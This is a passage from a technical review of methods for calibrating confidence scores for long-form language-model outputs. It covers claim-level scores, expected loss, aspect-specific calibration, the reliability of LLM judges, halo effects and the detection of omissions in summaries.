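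In the same comparison, the average of scores for individual claims tracked accuracy better than the probability of the whole text. On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, the mean claim entailment score had correlations of 0.73 and 0.69 with the share of correct claims, while the length-normalised probability of the whole text had a correlation of 0.03 for both models. The correlations for whole-text probability were much higher with GPT-4o mini (0.56) and GPT-4o (0.47), but still lower than those for claim entailment (0.68 and 0.56).

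King and colleagues assessed whether an AI agent had completed its task, which is an all-or-nothing target. Their method splits task completion into conditions that must all hold, asks a language model for the probability of each, and multiplies the probabilities. The table compares three rules for combining the probabilities on 192 office-workflow tasks, using the same conditions and probabilities for each rule.

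| Rule | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The product was much better calibrated than the minimum or the mean, but it ranked the outcomes slightly worse. On 187 coding tasks, its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the minimum and 0.25 for the mean, and all three AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.57. The product is therefore worth using to get a believable estimate of the chance of success, but not when only a ranking is needed.

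Some of the product's good calibration may come from two errors cancelling out. Language models tend to state confidences that are too high, and multiplying them brings the total down. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a wrong ten-step answer with 80% confidence in every step. The product is 11%, which looks sensible but hides that the individual confidences are too high. If the score is the minimum instead of the product, it can be 11% only if the model gives some step a confidence of 11%. Training on the minimum therefore encourages a model to identify the step most likely to be wrong, even when the training data only record whether the final answer was right.

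Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Text Generation*, treat individual claims and the whole output separately. They calibrate the scores of individual claims, and for the whole output they use a conformal method, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate on similar new cases. On biographies, both approaches worked well across the full dataset but poorly within subgroups, such as those based on the subject's gender. Adding subgroup information improved both.

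### Confidence as a range of scores

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ambiguity of a label such as "80% confident" by replacing the single number with a distribution over possible grades. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to a grade of 0.8, while another assigns 80% to a grade of 1 and 20% to a grade of 0. The expected grade is 0.8 in both cases, but only the second model gives its answer any chance of being perfect.

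Huang and colleagues also treat correctness as a distribution, because graders may disagree about a long answer. For most of their tasks, GPT-4 graded the answers, and they converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. They obtained the model's confidence distribution in two ways. In the first, they had the model grade its own answer repeatedly and counted how often it gave each grade. In the second, they sampled more answers and counted how often each level of similarity to the original occurred.

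They compare the two distributions with three measures:

- ECE-M calculates a calibration error for each grade and averages these errors, weighting each by how common the grade is. If a model often gives the grade 0.6 a probability of 30%, about 30% of those answers should receive that grade.
- Correlation compares the expected grade under the model's distribution with the expected grade from the evaluator, to test whether the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones.
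- Selective F1 tests a decision. The system accepts an answer if the model's probability of reaching a required grade is high enough, and the measure balances the share of accepted answers that are good enough against the share of good answers that it accepts.

ECE-M ignores the distance between grades, so it treats a prediction of 0.8 as no better than 0 for an answer that deserves 1. It can also make a useless score look reasonable. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, a baseline that gave nearly every answer the lowest grade had an ECE-M of 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% for repeated self-grading. The baseline's correlation was 0.7%, compared with 16.3% for self-grading, and its selective F1 was zero.

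Similarity between samples worked better than self-grading on ASQA, with a correlation of 46.8%. On news summaries, its correlation was 15.5%, against 19.2% for self-grading, and its ECE-M was 64.5%, against 15.2%. Two good summaries can include different details, so low similarity doesn't mean that either should get a low grade. The five models in the study, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old, but this problem doesn't depend on the model.

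### Uncertainty as expected loss

Decision theory offers a general way to bring the use into the score. Wang and Holmes (2025), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from a utility u(a, y), which measures how good answer a would be if y were a correct answer. The utility could be a similarity score or a judgement by another language model. The expected utility of a is

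EU(a) = Σ p(y | x) · u(a, y), summed over possible answers y

where p(y | x) is the model's own probability for y, which in practice comes from sampling. The best answer is the one with the highest expected utility. If loss is the opposite of utility, so that a perfect match has a loss of zero, the model's uncertainty about the prompt is the lowest expected loss that any candidate answer can achieve:

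U(x) = minₐ Σ p(y | x) · loss(a, y)

Suppose a model answers the question "Which oceans border the USA?" ten times. Four answers name only the Pacific, three name the Pacific and the Atlantic, and three name the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Arctic. The table shows two kinds of expected loss for each answer.

| Answer | Chance of any mismatch | Expected number of wrong or missing oceans |
|---|---|---|
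| Pacific | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pacific, Atlantic | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic | 0.7 | 1.1 |

If only a perfect list is useful, the best choice is "Pacific", with an expected loss of 0.6. If each wrong or missing ocean adds the same amount to the loss, the best choice is "Pacific, Atlantic", with an expected loss of 0.7. Even with the same samples, both the best answer and the uncertainty depend on the loss.

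This also solves the problem that optional details cause for semantic entropy. If the user doesn't care which supporting facts appear, the utility can give them no weight, and the expected loss will be low.

Wang and Holmes extend ECE to graded answers by grouping prompts by expected loss and averaging the gap between expected and actual loss. They consider the measures of Huang and colleagues hard to interpret because those measures don't specify which similarity to use or how to add up the errors.

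In tests on five sets of questions, expected loss was generally better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, except on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The prompts asked for one-line answers, so these results are only weak evidence about long reports. Calibration also varied considerably between models. For translations into Kurdish and Tamil, the average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

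### Building the task into the score

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each sampled text into a form suited to the task before calculating the expected loss. A list of oceans becomes a set, and a summary becomes a graph of relations such as "Paris is the capital of France". The best answer can then combine parts of several samples. For sets and graphs, if each wrong or missing item adds the same loss, the best answer contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If the model names a different ocean each time, no item qualifies and the best answer is the empty set, which amounts to abstaining.

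Tomov and colleagues tested four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models on five kinds of output, with 20 samples per prompt. On four of the five, expected loss predicted answer quality better than established scores such as semantic entropy did. The exception was questions with a single right answer, for which many of those scores were designed.

In their summaries, the best method depended on the chosen loss. Combining relations from several samples gave the smallest distance from the reference graph for all four models. But on F1, which balances wrong relations against missing ones, another way of generating summaries did better for every model. For Qwen3 4B, the combined graph had an F1 of 0.222, compared with 0.239 for greedy decoding. Keeping only relations that appear in at least half of the samples probably removes some correct ones along with the errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making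 Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) apply expected utility to tutoring and peer review. They note that the rule is optimal only for the chosen utility. They also tried planning for the worst plausible case, which sometimes made the results worse by favouring generic replies.

A high expected loss is a more reliable signal than a low one. If there is one correct answer and the samples are far apart, they can't all be close to it. But samples that agree can share a mistake, so a low expected loss doesn't show that they are close to the correct answer.

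### What people do with the number

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a long answer calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." and rewarded text that led to such predictions. In automated and human evaluations, the model was much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy alone, and about as accurate.

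*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 uncertainty methods whose stated purpose was to help users make decisions. Of the 22 test sets used in at least two of the papers on these methods, 15 had a fixed list of options. Only two combined a realistic use, realistic inputs and questions that people find difficult, and none involved decisions with serious consequences.

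Devic and colleagues also question whether better calibration leads to better decisions. They cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that people did better on a real task with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. Devic and colleagues call for studies that compare people given advice with an uncertainty estimate, advice without one, or no advice. Such studies cost more than running a benchmark, but they argue that the harm from a misleading score can outweigh this expense if users lose trust in the system. Much of their evidence on human decisions comes from older prediction systems, so the effect of showing scores beside long generated text is still largely unknown.

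Users can reasonably want a single number. A person deciding whether to send a document has little use for 25 claim scores or a distribution over grades. Expected utility is a single number, but someone has to decide what the answer will be used for before calculating it. Whatever number is reported, its label should state what it means. "29% chance that every claim is right" and "about 82% of claims are right" both describe the five-claim answer, and a reader is unlikely to confuse them.

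A system that doesn't know how people will use an answer can store a score for each claim and combine the scores later. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It uses claim scores to decide which claims to accept, look up or pass to a person, and calculates a mean or minimum score only when needed.

The separate scores are also useful when the overall score is wrong. In one of King and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to open a support case with an invalid status, then corrected the mistake and finished the task. The overall confidence was only 0.08 because the condition about following the rules had a score of 0.10, based on the first attempt. Someone who saw only the 0.08 would probably have rejected good work. With the separate scores, a user could trace the low confidence to that attempt, find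 the correction and accept the result.

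## Can each quality of an answer have its own calibrated score?

In principle, each quality can have its own calibrated score. An analyst can choose a quality, have people mark a set of answers on it, and calibrate a score against their marks. But no system tested so far appears to give calibrated scores for correctness, completeness and creativity together. The closest work calibrates several scores for summaries, but creativity isn't among them, and most of the marks come from models instead of people. In the LoVeC paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that research on long answers has concentrated on factuality because invented facts remain a serious problem and graders can judge facts more objectively than creativity or coherence.

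### Why one score can't serve every aspect

Suppose summary A of a drug trial includes all five main findings but gets a date wrong, while summary B has no errors but omits a finding. A single score has to rank one above the other, so its ranking will be wrong for either completeness, where A is better, or correctness, where B is better.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested how often this matters. They compared 14 uncertainty methods using 31 automatic measures of summary quality, which cover relevance, factual consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and overall quality. The table shows prediction-rejection ratios (PRRs) for three of the methods on Llama 2's summaries of 1,906 emails. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own summary is true.

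| Quality measure | Sequence log-probability | Mean token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with a reference summary) | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| SummaC (factual consistency) | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| UniEval, consistency | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| UniEval, relevance | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| UniEval, fluency | −0.05 | −0.38 | −0.23 |
| UniEval, coherence | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.76 |
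| GPT-3.5, coherence | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

Sequence log-probability appears mildly useful when summaries are judged only by ROUGE-L, but worse than chance when they are judged only by SummaC. P(True) does so badly on UniEval's coherence measure that discarding the summaries with the lowest scores would mostly remove coherent ones. Reversing the score would fix that but turn its small advantage on SummaC into a disadvantage.

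Some of the disagreement comes from the measures rather than the aspects. SummaC and UniEval are both meant to measure factual consistency, yet sequence log-probability has a PRR of −0.13 on one and 0.14 on the other. On coherence, its PRR is 0.18 when UniEval scores it and −0.30 when GPT-3.5 scores it using a definition of coherence and a reference summary. At least some of these labels must therefore be wrong. The type of text also matters. On summaries of BBC articles, sequence log-probability had a PRR of 0.72 for UniEval's coherence measure.

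He and colleagues also used human marks, though only for 100 dialogue summaries by GPT-3.5, in which annotators had marked seven kinds of error. The researchers had no access to GPT-3.5's internals, so they could test only four methods, all of which compare sampled answers. Here are the PRRs for two of them.

| Kind of error | Similarity of wording | Spread of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is not in the source | 0.31 | 0.29 |
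| Detail attached to the wrong person or thing | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| Opinion stated as fact | 0.55 | −1.12 |
| Wrong inference | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Wrong tense or modal verb | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Contradiction of the source | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Subtle change of meaning | 0.03 | −0.35 |

PRR can fall below −1 if a few very bad outputs get the highest confidence. None of the four methods had a positive PRR for all seven kinds of error, and all four were better than chance for only one kind, information that is not in the source. With 100 summaries, the individual figures are imprecise. All seven kinds are factual errors, so the human marks don't measure coherence or completeness. These results suggest that even correctness may be too broad for one score.

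Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are now old, the study ran each experiment only once, and no direct replication with newer models seems to exist. The exact figures probably don't apply to current models, but the conflict between summaries A and B still does, because it depends on the aspects and not on the model.

### Building a score for one aspect

The procedure has five steps: define the aspect, collect labels, obtain a raw score, map it to a probability, and check the result.

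A definition is good if two people who apply it separately would usually give the same mark. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), for example, separates coherence, which concerns the order and flow of a whole summary, from fluency, which concerns the form of individual sentences. It treats relevance as more subjective than factual consistency because people can disagree about what a summary should include. Describing each mark also helps. On the five-point coherence scale used in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a summary with a 4 may be slightly awkward in ways that don't hinder understanding, while a summary with a 3 has clear gaps in logic or abrupt transitions in one or two places. For the drug trial, "complete" could mean that a summary includes all five findings on a list that two doctors have agreed on, but creativity is harder to define this way.

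The labels should come from people like those who will rely on the score. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two groups of people who rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the gap. The two groups seem to have valued different things. A score calibrated to the experts' ratings could therefore be badly calibrated for the crowdworkers.

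Better instructions for an LLM judge can't replace human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified marking criteria without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other but not more with people.

The raw score can be an LLM judge's mark, the model's own stated confidence, or the agreement among several judges. It doesn't have to be calibrated yet, but it must rank good answers above bad ones. Agreement between repeated runs of one judge may not rank them that way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each mark 300 answers three times. Llama gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%. Their marks correlated with human marks at only 0.275 and 0.340, although the nine human markers agreed closely. Both judges are small and dated, and the answers came from a version of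 GPT-2, so stronger judges may well do better. But when a judge nearly always repeats its marks, there is almost no variation to turn into a confidence score, however good the marks are.

Agreement among different judges is more useful for finding bad criteria. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) removes criteria on which several judges often disagree. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.60 to 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges still marked too many items as satisfied, at 56% to 63% compared with 47% for people.

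Other judges are too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges nearly always agreed when experts said a criterion was not met, but agreed only 22% to 49% of the time when experts said it was met. Since the bias can go in either direction, an analyst needs labels to correct it.

The correction can be simple. Suppose a judge gives 200 summaries a 4 for coherence, and human markers consider 130 of them coherent enough to publish. A new summary with a 4 then gets a probability of 130/200 = 0.65. The 200 summaries must be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write the judge's instructions or choose the method. Another held-out set is needed to test whether about 65% of the summaries given a probability of 0.65 are coherent enough to publish.

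The result can be a range of likely marks, such as 3 to 4, instead of a probability. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used conformal methods to construct ranges meant to contain the human mark 90% of the time. On two sets of summaries, the ranges contained it 83% to 88% of the time at first, and more than 90% after their end points were adjusted. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines ranges from several judges. It uses 40% of the data to calibrate each judge, 10% to combine them and 50% for testing, and reports results for each quality separately. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold only on average across documents, so the ranges for difficult documents may be too narrow.

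Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, offer an early example of a calibrated score for something other than truth. Their score measures confidence that a model's description of a piece of code is similar enough to what a human developer would write. In one example, a poor description had a raw confidence of 0.82 and a good one had 0.81. The poor description contained nothing false, but it left out information that the developer had included. Their method changed the scores to 0.42 and 0.87. Rescaling alone can't have reversed the order, because an increasing function would have kept 0.82 above 0.81. The method also adds worked examples to the prompt, which changes the token probabilities.

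### Checking each aspect separately

A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough, since giving every answer the same score can achieve it. The Brier score helps to expose this. It is the average squared difference between the score sᵢ and the outcome zᵢ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − zᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a share p of the answers pass, giving every answer a score of p results in a Brier score of p(1 − p). If 20% of summaries are complete, this is 0.16, so a completeness score with a Brier score above 0.16 does worse on this measure than giving every summary a score of 0.2.

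An LLM judge can be reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that has LLM judges mark each criterion separately and reports how reliable they are on each. In a test of the software on 100 invented chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time, but gave exactly the right mark for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity only 38% to 58% of the time. An exact match was easier for factual accuracy, which had just two possible marks, and the judge was within one step of the right mark on the other four qualities 85% to 93% of the time. It showed a clearer weakness in judging length, catching 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

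In another test, two judges marked research reports against 931 criteria written by experts. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, compared with about 15% of those about lists or depth. An average reliability across all the criteria would have hidden this difference.

An analyst should also repeat the check for each new type of text. Bakman and colleagues found that thresholds for correctness set on trivia could fail badly on maths. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of LLM judges' confidence had not tested whether a calibration fitted on one task still works on another.

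### Calibrating several scores for summaries

In *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, Liu, Brahma and Henao (April 2026) applied much of this procedure to several qualities at once. Metrics such as FineSurE use a large language model to grade a summary's completeness, conciseness and faithfulness to its source. This is expensive, so Liu and colleagues trained a much cheaper model to predict the grades and then calibrated its predictions. A calibrated conciseness score of 0.85 therefore predicts an average FineSurE grade of 0.85, not an 85% chance that a reader will find the summary concise.

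Their method has three stages.

1. A linear model predicts a raw score for each quality from an embedding of each document and its summary.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the pairs into 256 groups with similar embeddings, because a raw score of 0.7 may need a different correction for a news story than for a medical text.
3. Within each group, isotonic regression fits a function that maps raw scores to grades and never decreases.

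Isotonic regression merges points that are out of order. Suppose four summaries have raw scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and grades of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The middle two grades fall when they should rise, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5. The fitted values are then 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, with straight lines joining neighbouring values. The full method is called group isotonic regression binning (GIRB).

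The table shows results on held-out summaries from FeedSum, a large collection of summaries by different systems. The coherence grades come from UniEval and the others from FineSurE. The Brier score here is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual grades.

| Quality | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.106 | 0.084 |
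| Conciseness | 0.094 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Faithfulness | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Coherence | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

GIRB roughly halved the calibration error for completeness and conciseness, reduced it less for faithfulness, and left it unchanged for coherence, where there was almost no error to correct. An older method that sorts predictions into bins and uses the average grade in each bin did nearly as well, with errors of 0.065, 0.052, 0.044 and 0.015.

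The Brier scores are less encouraging. The score for completeness after calibration is 0.084, and its square root is 0.29, so the predicted completeness still typically misses the actual grade by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions may be accurate on average over thousands of summaries, but they are unreliable for a single summary.

Liu and colleagues also had the model predict the average grade that several systems' summaries of the same document would get, so that a user could see whether a given summary was above average. Calibration raised the accuracy of this comparison from 63% to 70% for completeness but lowered it slightly for conciseness, from 74% to 73%.

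All of these grades come from models, so calibrating to them reproduces their mistakes. The only test with human grades covers faithfulness, so nobody has yet shown with human labels that the method works for completeness, conciseness or coherence. In that test, GIRB lowered the ECE of an LLM judge's scores from 0.017 to 0.007 but raised the Brier score from 0.052 to 0.060, which means the calibrated scores were further from the human grades on average.

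Replacing the models' grades with human ones would be expensive. Calibration used 30% of FeedSum's 76,945 examples, or about 23,000, which is an average of only 90 for each of the 256 groups. A project with a few hundred human grades could realistically fit one correction per aspect, but not one for each type of document.

### How confident are judges in their own marks?

A judge can also give the probability that its mark is right, and a system can use this to decide which marks a person should check. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested such confidence estimates on students' answers to science questions. Seven open models decided whether each answer met a given criterion. The study compared three kinds of confidence: a number from 1 to 10 that the model gave with its verdict, the share of five repeated votes that agreed, and the probability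 of the "yes" or "no" token. The table averages the results for the four largest models over three datasets.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.142 | 0.63 |
| Agreement of five votes | 0.221 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.242 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three, including for the smaller models, where its average ECE was 0.197. It also takes a fifth as much compute as voting. None of the three ranked verdicts well, and voting was barely better than chance. One reason is that the scores hardly varied. All five votes agreed about 90% of the time, and 86% of the stated and token-based confidences were above 0.8, although the large models' verdicts were right only 73% to 78% of the time.

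The large models' unadjusted stated confidence had worse Brier scores on all three datasets than if every verdict had been given a confidence equal to the average accuracy on that dataset. The stated confidence scored 0.209, 0.183 and 0.213, while the average accuracy would have scored about 0.19, 0.17 and 0.19. Using the average accuracy requires some labelled answers, but so does any other calibration.

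The practical value also varied a lot between datasets. Suppose a school accepts automatic marks only if at most 10% are wrong. Using stated confidence, the large models could mark an average of 31% of the answers on one dataset, 17% on another and 4% on the one with the longest answers. Teachers would have to mark the rest.

Judges may be even less well calibrated in other settings. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found ECEs of 0.39 to 0.47 for GPT-4o, depending on how it measured confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a small linear model to estimate confidence from a judge's internal activations. The model's estimates were better calibrated than the alternatives for every type of judge it was tested on, but the method requires access to those activations.

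The science criteria mostly test whether a student has made a correct point. A judge's confidence in its marks for coherence or originality could behave quite differently, and there is little evidence on this.

### Asking a model for several self-ratings

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had a model rate several qualities after each answer instead of rating only its confidence. It gave ratings from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals. The list comes from a psychological theory of how people evaluate situations. The study tests only whether the ratings predict failure, not whether models have such feelings.

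Across 12 models and 38 tasks, ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best single rating had an average AUROC about 10 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8 points higher for open ones. Choosing the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results probably inflated these gains somewhat.

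How the ratings were combined mattered more than how many there were. The table shows the change in AUROC, compared with using confidence alone.

| Combination | Proprietary, standard tasks | Open, standard tasks | Proprietary, hard tasks | Open, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Learned (gradient boosting) | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.17 |

A plain average did worse than confidence alone because it weighted uninformative ratings, such as pleasantness, as heavily as effort. The learned combination did better, but needed examples with known outcomes.

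These ratings don't measure separate aspects of an answer. A high effort rating may mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show whether a summary is incomplete or just dull. The tasks include coding, maths, science and reading comprehension, with hardly any open-ended writing, and failure was harder to predict on subjective tasks than on objective ones. A model could also rate the completeness and creativity of its answers, but those ratings would need their own labels and tests.

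### Halo effects

Separate scores are useful only if they measure different things. People who rate several qualities often let an overall impression influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. An LLM judge may similarly score a summary too high for completeness because the prose is polished.

Ordinary test data can hide this problem. If most well-written summaries are also complete, a completeness score that mainly reflects good writing will look accurate. But it will fail where a separate score matters most, such as on a well-written summary that omits a drug's side effects.

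The size of the halo effect is hard to measure because real qualities often go together too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied essay marks from 12 LLM judges and calculated the correlation between marks for different traits after removing the part that true differences in ability could explain. The average was 0.26, with individual judges' values ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. This average was similar to the highest value for the human raters, whose values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. But when the study analysed people and LLM judges together, the same human raters' values rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The paper concludes that such figures are not comparable across studies that use different methods or tests, and that this applies to its own planned comparison too. LLM judges clearly can show halo effects, but it is not clear whether they are more prone to them than people are.

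The usual precaution is to mark one criterion at a time. Autorubric makes a separate call for every judge and criterion, so three judges and six criteria require 18 calls per answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls for its main results. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) adds a check in which a language model searches the judge's written reasoning for evidence that belongs to a different quality. For example, a relevance mark is suspect if the reasoning for it mentions only grammar. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the mark.

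A more direct test is to change one quality and see which scores change. Deleting a finding from the drug-trial summary should lower its completeness score and leave its fluency score about the same. Rao and Callison-Burch invented conversations with similar conflicts between qualities, including some that sound natural but are factually wrong. Human labels need the same care, because if people's impression of one quality affects their marks for another (a halo effect), a score calibrated to those marks will reproduce the error. Having different people mark different qualities reduces this risk.

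### Combining aspect scores

Suppose a summary has a 0.9 chance of being correct and a 0.5 chance of being complete, and both figures are well calibrated. It is tempting to multiply them and report a 0.45 chance that the summary is both. This is right only if the two are independent. The limits that King and colleagues use for claims also apply to aspects:

max(0, 0.9 + 0.5 − 1) ≤ P(correct and complete) ≤ min(0.9, 0.5)

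The chance of both is therefore anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. The table shows how 100 summaries with these scores could turn out.

| Relation between the aspects | Both | Only correct | Only complete | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Most overlap | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Here the product is off by at most 0.05, but the possible range widens quickly with more aspects or less extreme scores. If two aspects each score 0.5, the chance that an answer has both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the original summary also has a 0.6 chance of being creative, the product is 0.27, but the chance that it is correct, complete and creative could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

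Aspects of an answer are often not independent. A longer summary can include more findings but also more mistakes, so correctness tends to fall as completeness rises. When Bouchard and colleagues removed doubtful claims from biographies, the text became more accurate but less complete. An easy source document, by contrast, makes a summary more likely to be good in every aspect. Which effect is stronger depends on the task.

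Some aspect scores are proportions, not probabilities. If eleven of a summary's twelve claims are right and it includes four of the five main findings, multiplying the two proportions gives 0.73, which isn't the probability of any event. It can't be the chance that the summary is both error-free and complete, because the summary has one wrong claim and omits one main finding.

A weighted average avoids the problem of dependence. If a user cares three times as much about correctness as about completeness, the expected grade is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.8, regardless of how the two aspects are related. Autorubric combines its criteria in roughly this way. But strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another, so a complete summary with a dangerous error may get a respectable grade. A weighted average therefore suits users who can accept such trade-offs.

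Someone who needs every summary to be both correct and complete should calibrate a score for that combined condition. If the same people have labeled both aspects of the same held-out summaries, the existing labels are enough. The analyst groups summaries with similar pairs of scores and counts how many were both correct and complete. If 42 out of 100 summaries with correctness scores near 0.9 and completeness scores near 0.5 met both conditions, the combined score is 0.42. This is harder when the labels for different aspects come from different sets of answers, because the analyst can't use them to count how often the same answer meets both conditions.

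## How can uncertainty about omissions be measured?

A score based on token probabilities uses only the tokens in the answer, so it can't detect what a summary leaves out. Suppose a summary of the drug trial has 60 tokens, each with probability 0.95, and doesn't mention that side effects were more common in patients over seventy. A second version adds this finding in 20 more tokens, each with probability 0.7.

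| Summary | Sum of log-probabilities | Average | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the finding | −3.08 | −0.051 | 0.95 |
| With the finding | −10.21 | −0.128 | 0.70 |

The summary that omits the side effects does better on all three scores. Claim scores have the same problem. If the model is 70% sure of the finding about side effects and 95% sure of every other claim, leaving that finding out raises the mean, product and minimum of its confidence in the claims. Sampling more summaries helps only if some of them mention the finding.

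Omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations of medical summaries. In one, clinicians found 46 omissions but only five invented statements in 147 summaries of patient charts. In the other, 47% of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries had omissions and 42% had invented statements.

### Changing the source instead of the summary

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested how well token probabilities detect omissions. They took 80 meeting summaries and made a copy of each with one fact removed. They then used four open models to compute the average log-probability of each summary given the source. These averages separated the complete summaries from the incomplete ones with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.60.

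Their own method changes the fact in the source and keeps the summary the same. For example, "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" becomes "Nearly two thirds of primary schools performed well". The score is the resulting drop in the summary's average log-probability ℓ:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | edited source)

A summary that mentions the three quarters fits the edited source less well, so Δ should be large. If Δ is close to zero, the summary probably omits the fact.

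| Score | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability, source unchanged | 0.58–0.60 |
| One replacement for the fact | 0.71–0.78 |
| Average over up to three replacements | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deleting the fact from the source | 0.73–0.79 |
| Replacements shuffled between examples | 0.53–0.55 |
| One replacement, minus the effect of a paraphrase | 0.59–0.62 |

The poor result for shuffled replacements shows that the edit has to target the right fact. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also lowers the summary's probability, and subtracting this effect removes most of the advantage over the plain average. Much of the signal may therefore come from shared wording, though the subtraction also adds noise and so may overstate the effect of wording.

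The method also needs someone to choose which fact to test, so it can't find an omission that nobody has thought of. A model can instead be asked to find whatever is missing, but in *AbsenceBench* (2025) the language models of the time were poor at detecting missing text, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. They improved considerably when a placeholder marked each gap, but real summaries have no such markers.

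### What counts as complete

Most measures of completeness therefore start with a list of required points and check each one:

completeness = number of required points in the answer / number of required points

The trial summary includes four of the five main findings, so its completeness is 0.8. Deciding what belongs on the list of main findings is the difficult part, and researchers have done this in several ways.

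*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) measures completeness using key facts, short sentences that each state one important piece of information from the source. A language model checks whether each key fact follows from the summary and, if so, which sentences support it. In tests on news summaries, FineSurE's completeness scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 when people wrote the key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 wrote them. The correlation was only 0.31 for G-Eval, in which GPT-4 gives an overall grade, so checking a list helps even if the list is imperfect.

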